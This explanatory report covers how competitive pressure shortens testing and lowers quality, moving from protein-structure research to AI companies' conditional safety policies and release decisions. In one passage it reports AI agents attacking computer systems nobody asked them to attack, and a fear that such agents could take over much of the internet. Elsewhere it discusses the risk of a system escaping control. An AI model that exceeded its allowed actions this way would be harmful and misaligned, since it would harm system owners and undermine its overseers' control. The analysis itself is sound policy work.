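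Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team first grows a crystal of the protein, which can take many attempts. It then exposes the crystal to X-rays and builds a model of the protein that fits the resulting pattern. More time on the crystal gives sharper data, and more time on the model gives a better fit. The team decides when the result is good enough to submit.

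Most journals require the team to deposit its result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, so researchers can compare the quality of thousands of projects. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: the resolution of the data, meaning how fine a detail it shows; how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the team set aside while building it; and how often the protein in the model bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these figures itself, so a team can't make a hurried result look better than it is.

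The dates in the archive show how long each team took between collecting its X-ray data and depositing the result, but not how long it spent growing the crystal. They also show which teams were in a race. The archive keeps each deposit secret until the result becomes public. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team deposited the same protein, or a very similar one, before the first team's result became public.

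The main analysis covers 20,434 newly solved proteins, about 7 per cent of which were in such a race. Hill and Stein predicted which proteins would attract competition by estimating how often other scientists would cite each result. They based the estimates only on what a team could have known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. The comparisons below are between a prominent protein, at the 90th percentile of estimated citations, and an obscure one, at the 10th.

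In ordinary university and company laboratories, about 6 per cent of projects on obscure proteins ended in a race, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for prominent proteins. Teams also finished projects on prominent proteins about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 1.8 years. The quality of their results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which in a bell-shaped distribution would move an average result down to about the 24th percentile.

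### Are prominent proteins just harder?

The difficulty of prominent proteins seems to explain little of the loss of quality, since allowing for the proteins' size and weight reduced the estimated loss by only about a tenth. Careless scientists choosing famous problems is not the main explanation either. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same person, the loss was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

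A better comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins for other scientists to use. These groups have less reason to care about publishing first. 19 per cent of their results led to a journal article, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories. If prominent proteins were harder to solve, these groups should have found them harder too.

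| Prominent proteins compared with obscure ones | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The structural-genomics groups, which were under less pressure, spent more time on prominent proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less. Both did worse work on prominent proteins, but quality fell much more in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the two declines, about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider it conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some pressure too.

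These groups are not a perfect stand-in for laboratories without rivals, because they had larger teams and usually worked on simpler proteins. They also took over a year less than ordinary laboratories on average, mainly because they rarely wrote an accompanying article, so a quick release doesn't always mean the work was rushed. The more useful evidence comes from the ordinary laboratories, which hurried most and lost the most quality where they had most reason to expect a rival.

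The most direct comparison gives this conclusion less support. Projects in an observed race finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein's main explanation is that an observed race is a poor measure of the threat a team felt. Many teams hurry because they fear a rival that never appears, and their projects are counted as uncontested.

To get around this, they compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more competition because they matter more for medicine, but they are slightly less complex if anything. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the comparison implies that the extra competition led teams to finish about two months sooner, with results about 0.2 standard deviations worse. This is valid only if competition is the only reason that results for human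 proteins differ in quality from results for other proteins.

But poor measurement is probably not the whole explanation, because it should shrink the estimated effects on speed and quality by about the same proportion. In the direct comparison, the effect on speed is about a twelfth as large as in the comparison using human proteins. If the effect on quality had shrunk as much, raced projects would still have been about 0.6 standard deviations worse, a difference the study could easily have detected. So the raced projects may differ in some other way that offsets the effect of haste on quality. For example, teams able to finish close to a rival may be unusually skilled.

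### Telling scientists about a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they varied the threat of competition. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that the chance of another team doing similar work was below 10 per cent, and others that it was above 90 per cent. The first group expected to finish the project in 17 months, and the second in 11.

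The biologists also said which checks they would carry out before submitting. The group with a likely rival scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six checks, with drops of between 5 and 10 per cent for repeating the main experiments and running additional ones. So the scientists planned to spend about a third less time but skip only a few checks. Perhaps they would have worked longer hours or left out extensions to the project, although people may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check.

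The answers suggest that scientists feel a much larger threat than the number of observed races implies. Respondents put the chance of a rival at 57 per cent for a project likely to appear in a middling journal and 72 per cent for one likely to appear in a top journal. This 15-point difference is about four times the difference in observed races between obscure and prominent proteins.

Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses. In every field, scientists who read about a likely rival planned to spend less time on the project, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and those who did described hypothetical projects. But Hill and Stein chose at random who read about a rival, so the difficulty of the work cannot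 explain the difference between the groups.

### Paying for the work twice

Getting a rough result early can be better for everyone than waiting for a good one. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had hurried and published half as many species a year earlier, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

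Protein structures are usually different, because improving one means growing a new crystal and starting again. Suppose a team rushes out a poor structure in six months when a good one would have taken a year. If another team then spends a year producing the good one, the work takes a year and a half in total. Medical trials can have the same problem. In a trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, some volunteers received half doses by mistake, probably because of time pressure, and correcting the trial would have required new volunteers.

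About 35 per cent of protein structures from ordinary laboratories lack the resolution that one expert guideline recommends for designing drugs, and drug makers use low-quality structures less often. Later teams recover about three-quarters of the quality lost on prominent proteins, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The range depends on what counts as a repair. The higher figure includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the original, so the lower one seems closer to the cost of haste. Even that may be too high, since some teams would have solved a protein again for other reasons, or may have saved money by building on the first result.

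### How much does coming second cost?

Scientists who hurry may be responding to an exaggerated fear. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what happens to teams that lose a race. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which each team had deposited its work before learning of the other's. The losers could no longer change much, so later differences in how the papers fared mainly reflect the reward for being first. The winner was also hard to predict from the teams' experience or reputation.

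The penalty for losing was much smaller than in a winner-takes-all race. The second paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the first, or about 44 per cent of the two papers' total. It was only 2.6 per cent less likely to appear in a journal, but nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the top ten. Most of the citation loss came from publishing in a less prestigious journal.

Papers released within a month of the first paper had as many citations as it did, while those released eight months after it had about half as many. Differences between the teams may explain part of this gap, since a team with weaker work may also take longer to publish it.

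Hill and Stein then asked other structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The table compares their average answers with what happened to all projects in the archive and to the projects most like the imagined one.

| | Scientists' expectation | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
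| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Multiplying the chance of losing by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent using the scientists' estimates, but only about 1 per cent for the most similar projects. Such exaggerated fear would make people stop work too soon, even by their own standards. Suppose a paper would receive 100 citations if published first, and there is a 2 per cent chance each month that a rival publishes. Under the stopping rule for a leader that may be caught, a scientist who would lose 21 citations by being beaten should keep improving the paper as long as another month adds more than 0.4 citations. A scientist who expects to lose 59 will stop when another month adds less than 1.2, or less than 3.5 if they also think the monthly chance is 6 per cent.

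The gap between fear and reality may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Scientists may have been thinking of any paper that would make theirs less original, while Hill and Stein counted only rivals with nearly the same protein. Losing also harms more than the paper itself. Teams that lost received 20 per cent fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34 per cent fewer. But scientists were also too pessimistic about whether they could still publish, and neither explanation applies to that.

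How much a team loses by coming second depends heavily on reputation. When a well-known team beat a little-known one, it received 65 per cent of their combined citations. When the little-known team won, it received only 46 per cent, so a well-known team could come second and still get more citations than the winner.

Scientists who discovered early enough that they had lost often slowed down. Teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a result took 1.4 years longer than teams that lost after depositing. They tended to add more proteins, and they studied how the protein worked instead of only describing its shape. They were also more likely to use a technique that builds on an existing structure, which the winner had just provided. Once they could no longer be first, they had less reason to hurry and could learn from the winner, like the followers in some of the theoretical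 models. (Teams that gave up are missing from this comparison.)

### From protein laboratories to AI companies

A laboratory that has collected its X-ray data is in much the same position as an AI company that has just trained a new system. Each could release its work now or take more time to make it more reliable, and each has to guess how close its rivals are because they all work partly in secret. If the most capable AI systems attract the most competition, companies may spend the least time checking the systems that most need it, just as the laboratories hurried most on prominent proteins.

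An AI company can fix some faults more easily than a biologist can. If it runs the system on its own computers, it can often correct them after release, just as other scientists could have added to Sibley's survey. But it cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded, or undo an accident. Early release is therefore a bigger problem when faults are hard to correct or could do serious damage before anyone notices.

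The reward for being first may also differ between AI and structural biology. A protein has one correct structure, so the second team's paper largely confirms the first. Two AI systems can have different strengths, and customers can use both or switch to the better one, so second place could be worth more in AI. But a company could lose far more than citations if the first system gave a rival a lasting advantage. A well-known company might lose little by releasing second, as a well-known laboratory can when it publishes second.

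Protein research laboratories hurried even though an independent archive measures the quality of everyone's work in the same way. AI safety is harder to measure, so a company that cuts its tests short has less reason to worry that outsiders will notice. AI companies also answer to investors and customers, and their mistakes can hurt people outside the race, whereas haste in structural biology mainly harmed other researchers and their funders.

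None of these studies follows a leader that knows it is ahead and expects a rival to catch up. The casinos are the nearest case, but they were defending an existing business. The biologists usually didn't know whether they were ahead, or even whether they had a rival.

In the early days of structural biology, a team could secure its lead by announcing that it had grown crystals of a protein, and others would usually leave it to finish the work. Hill and Stein's model suggests that this is a good moment to end a race, because the uncertain part is over and a second team adds little. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. A similar arrangement should be easier to monitor among leading AI companies, because there are far fewer of them than protein laboratories, but each company would have to give up a much larger prize to respect another's lead.

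## Documents: what AI companies say they will do as a lead shrinks

The biologists' custom of respecting a lead was informal, but some AI companies have published policies on how their precautions depend on competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also stated what it will do if it is clearly ahead and what will change if it loses that lead. These documents are evidence of what a company intends, or of what it wants others to think it intends.

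### A promise that ignored rivals

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for preventing AI catastrophes, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

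This promise held whatever other companies did. Anthropic withdrew it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Its unconditional plans include maintaining or improving its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

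Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. It says the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

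A leading company has weakened a published precaution and cited its competitors as the reason. Its stated worry is that less careful companies would take over, which is closer to benevolent preemption than to the commercial fear in the 1985 model. But a company that fell behind would also lose customers, and we can't tell from the text how much that mattered.

The argument also depends on how careful the rivals are. In Gan's model, a company that slowed down alone still made a catastrophe less likely. A lone pause would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, only if the rivals were much less careful than the company that paused, or if that company's safety research protected everyone and suffered badly from the pause.

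The timing also allows a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic loosened its policy because the policy was likely to become harder to comply with. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have triggered further requirements. However, a sincere worry about rivals would also have become more pressing at about that time.

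### Three situations and a gap

Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors apply mainly to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has probably doubled the rate of progress. For example, if a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would mean achieving the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in one year instead of two.

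| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay as needed until it at least matches their precautions |
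| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are almost level and at least one is careless, or when Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its rivals are. Most of the preemption models describe situations like these.

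This promise binds Anthropic only if every competitor is careful, a condition that is also hard to meet. If there are four competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent.

### When the lead runs out

The promise that applies when a company is ahead differs from the stopping rule for a leader who expects a rival to catch up. In the earlier example of a product that improves with testing, the developer did best to release at once if the hazard rate of a rival catching up was above 5 per cent a month.

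Suppose the rate is 8 per cent. It is then in the developer's interest to release now, but Anthropic's promise would hold it back for as long as it believed its lead was significant and it lacked a strong safety argument. Once it no longer believed its lead was significant, the promise would lapse and it would release. If the rate were 3 per cent, it would choose to test whether or not the promise still applied. A shrinking lead thus removes one reason to wait without obliging the developer to hurry. But a lead short enough to end the promise is often one a rival could soon erase, so the promise may well lapse when the developer is most tempted to release.

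Delay also uses up the lead on which the promise depends. Say that Anthropic is nine months ahead, stops to work on safety, and regards a lead of three months or less as insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing at the expected pace, the promise can hold it back for six months. If a strong safety argument takes eight months to build, the promise lapses two months too soon, and sooner still if a rival steals the company's secrets. (The three months are an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead.)

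The standard of proof is also lopsided. The promise starts to apply only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it stops applying once the company no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic could instead have promised to wait unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close. The choice of rule matters because rivals work partly in secret and people may overestimate them, as the structural biologists did. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

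After readers questioned the wording of the February version, Anthropic clarified in April that it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when no promise requires it. In the July version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, even in situations the promises don't cover. The policy therefore can't be read as an instruction to race, though it leaves the decision to pause in those situations entirely to the company.

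### Arguing from other companies' risks

When Anthropic does go ahead, it may defend the decision by pointing to the dangers that other companies' systems pose anyway, which it calls "marginal risk analysis". The strength of this defence depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a release carries a 2 per cent chance that somebody will use the system for a catastrophic attack. If four out of five potential attackers would otherwise use a rival's system, the release adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the total risk. But if the 2 per cent is the chance that the system itself escapes control, the rival's system is a separate danger, and the release adds nearly the full 2 points.

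The defence, like Tan's "suicide region", assumes that the rival will go ahead with an equally dangerous system anyway. It is weaker if holding back would change what the rival does.

Anthropic applies extra checks to such decisions. Normally its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the company's regular Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. When industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on the marginal risk argument, it must also use the report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk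 in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

These rules make it harder for a few executives to use competition as an excuse. But the people who approve the decision are all part of the company's own governance. The policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for one.

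### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have also made their precautions depend on their rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change to its safeguards and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

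Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if everyone adopted them. It also wrote that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Both companies revise these frameworks, so the current wording may differ.

OpenAI's condition depended on something a rival had already done, so it gave OpenAI no reason to release first. Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead depends on what its rivals are about to do, which is harder to judge correctly than what they have already done.

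### Is a conditional promise worth having?

Anthropic's old promise was less firm than some critics of the 2026 change assume. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. It had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

The theory gives a stronger reason to make such promises conditional. A company that promises to wait whatever happens may tempt its rival to overtake it, as an irrevocable commitment did in the second example of the 1985 model. A company that makes a conditional promise can still threaten to resume racing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that threat can sustain restraint.

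But conditional promises don't ensure that anyone waits. Suppose two companies each promise to test for six months if the other does. Both keep their word if they both test, and also if neither does. The firms in the second example have the same problem. To reach the better outcome, each company has to be able to see that the other is testing, and one of them has to be willing to start.

A further objection is that Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold. It decides how large its lead is, how careful its rivals are and whether its own safety argument is strong. It plans to have an outside party check about once a year that it follows its procedures, but this check doesn't cover whether those judgements were right.

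Critics also doubt that any such promise is enough to meet the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold and costly decisions but argues that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It added that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. A better-worded promise about when to release would not address that criticism, because the institute objects to the race itself.

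### Calls to slow everyone down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. The statement is useful evidence of pressure because it comes from several competing companies and from people with influence over their decisions. But it concerns the pace of development, so it doesn't show that anyone released a system too soon. The signatories were also self-selected, and their colleagues may disagree.

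Amodei went further two months later. He had previously said that substantially slowing the technology was untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must now improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He argued this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

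Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access at once, without waiting for other companies. It offered to slow down only together with others, and Amodei thought some of the coordination this required would be legally difficult without government help.

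A company that feared being overtaken would make this offer, but so would a leader that wanted to preserve its position, since a common speed limit tends to keep the leader ahead. Amodei himself says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that it would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The evaluators could still make restraint easier by exposing secret progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

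Anthropic has since begun to treat the pace of research as a separate policy question. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which the company says that rules against deploying dangerous models may need an added element covering the speed of development. With deployment rules alone, a company could delay every release and still race in private.

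In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. He considered a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He denied that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, which would be the plainest form of benevolent preemption. Yet he insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he accepts a similar argument when the rival is a state. He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's position, because a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

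### An accord without a speed limit

Between the two essays, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop or release a system.

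The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-regulate, and reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Gan also expected it to have little effect on speed.

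The accord's outside audits could affect the race indirectly. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence that they are all careful. The audits could supply some of that evidence if the companies shared the results with each other. Under the accord, each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, although the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

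### Weighing the companies' words

Companies write for several audiences at once. When Amodei signed the accord, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a company has reasons to appear both careful and ahead. Calls for regulation are equally hard to interpret. Mowshowitz thought a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

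A promise is better evidence of intent when keeping it requires giving something up. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. His word alone can't establish this, but outsiders can compare it with release dates. They can also look for cases in which the company was clearly ahead and had a system ready, since a company that never has a clear lead can keep its promise to wait without delaying a release.

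The documents also cannot show whether fear of rivals causes early deployment. A company that feared its competitors and one that simply found its old promise too expensive could publish the same explanation for dropping it. If competition then eased, only the company that feared its rivals should slow down. Anthropic has now made at least one decision that observers can compare with its statements. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

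## Observed conduct: AI leads and release decisions

Anthropic's pause counts as restraint by a leader only if Anthropic was ahead when it paused. Outsiders judge this by comparing companies' released models on standard tests, and the results depend on which models and tests they choose.

### How long is a lead?

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026) calculated it for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

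The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

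These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's level, not how long the rival still needs to reach the leader's. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and nobody knows how long Moonshot will take to gain the other 31 points. The measured gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

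The choice of tests also affects how large a lead appears. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests, and the gap became 12 points even though neither model had changed.

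A company deciding when to release a leading model will worry more about its nearest closed-model rival, which is usually much closer behind. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its general index for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 models to lead the index, up to June 2026, stayed first for a median of about seven weeks.

The lead changed faster still in the autumn of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 topped Artificial Analysis' index on 27 October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it by the first week of November, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026). By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

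Other rankings put different models first. In the same week, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh on Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of specialised professional work. So Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each have claimed the lead in late November.

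The leading model changes more often than the leading company. By Epoch AI's scores, Google took first place from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The next three models to take first place, up to June 2026, were also OpenAI's. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex in February, scored only 0.3 points lower, and its Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro in June. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error, which is several points.

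If rivals typically needed seven weeks to catch up, the hazard rate would be about 43 per cent a month. In the earlier example, a month of testing added 2 to the value of a release. At this hazard rate, the month would be worthwhile only if the developer lost less than about 5 by being caught. The true risk is lower, because many leading models lost first place to the same company's next model.

Public rankings also omit unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. The rankings are therefore least reliable for a company that is holding a model back for testing, because they understate its lead.

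### Copying after release

Releasing a model can shorten the developer's lead, because competitors can train their own models on the new model's answers, a practice called distillation. As in the theory, a leader has reason to hurry if rivals will soon catch up through their own research, but not if they can catch up only by copying what it releases.

American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on copying, but how much it matters in practice is disputed. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot improved Kimi even after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences, and that Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to its own technical innovations. If the defences worked, this shows that Moonshot can progress without easy copying, but it doesn't show how much copying helped before. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek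 R1*, regards the cost and effectiveness of distillation as unresolved.

Companies also differ in how much they lose when a rival matches them. Taboga compared share prices around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies with few other products, fell by 35 and 17 per cent respectively. Shares in Alphabet, which owns Google, fell by 6.5 per cent, and Alibaba's fell by 0.7 per cent. He suggests that companies with other products, loyal customers and plenty of computers are better protected, though other news was also moving prices that week.

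Customers can switch models easily, at least if they are software developers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models. Its average account uses more than five models, and 70 per cent of users buy from at least two providers, though people who choose such a service are probably less loyal than most. Easy switching makes an early release less valuable in the long run, but it also means a company earns most from its lead while the lead lasts, which is a reason not to use all of that time for testing.

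### Releases under pressure

Four releases show how companies have behaved when a rival was close. The useful questions for each are whether the company knew of a rival's move, changed its release date or cut its testing, and whether harm followed.

Google's Bard is the earliest case. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the New York Times reported within weeks that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its AI search engine. An advertisement showed a false answer from Bard about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tried Bard before its public launch in March had urged the company not to release it.

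Google clearly knew of its rival's move and hurried in response, and the main harm was to Google itself. But the leader in a preemption game moves first, and Google's rival had already moved. Google had developed similar chatbots before ChatGPT and kept them from the public, so it may also have concluded that it had lost the lead by being cautious.

The link between a rival's plans and shorter testing is clearest for GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to finish testing for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Google had published the conference date long before, so OpenAI could plan around it, but the report doesn't establish that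 OpenAI chose its launch date because of the conference.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Some testers had less than a week before the expected release of o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model. People familiar with the company blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

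The two periods are hard to compare. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, 117 days before its release, so people inside and outside the company could have examined earlier versions for much longer than a week. Automation can also make a short test as thorough as a long one used to be, so the length of a test may be a poor measure of what the company learned. But an early version can behave differently from the final one, and testers need time to discover some dangers because nobody has written a test for them yet.

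Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document, which it published about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model. The delay made that testing harder to verify, but it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

### OpenAI's second code red

In December 2025, OpenAI was in the position Google had been in three years earlier. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and taken first place on Epoch AI's index. On 1 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. He postponed work on other products, including advertising and shopping agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

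The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought this release forward from later in December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week, since the company had worked on the model for months.

The gaps between OpenAI's releases support Simo's account to some extent. From April 2025, models that set a new company record on Epoch AI's index came 55, 58 and 61 days apart. GPT-5.2 followed after 65 days, and its successor after another 56. If the code red brought the release forward, it was probably by days or a few weeks. This would still be a response to competition, and a week can matter if it is the last week of testing. But the employees reportedly made their request in order to improve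 the product, and none of these reports establishes that OpenAI dropped a safety test or that an earlier release caused harm.

The code red also slowed some products down. A company with a fixed number of engineers can't hurry everything, so a rival's success may bring one release forward while delaying several others.

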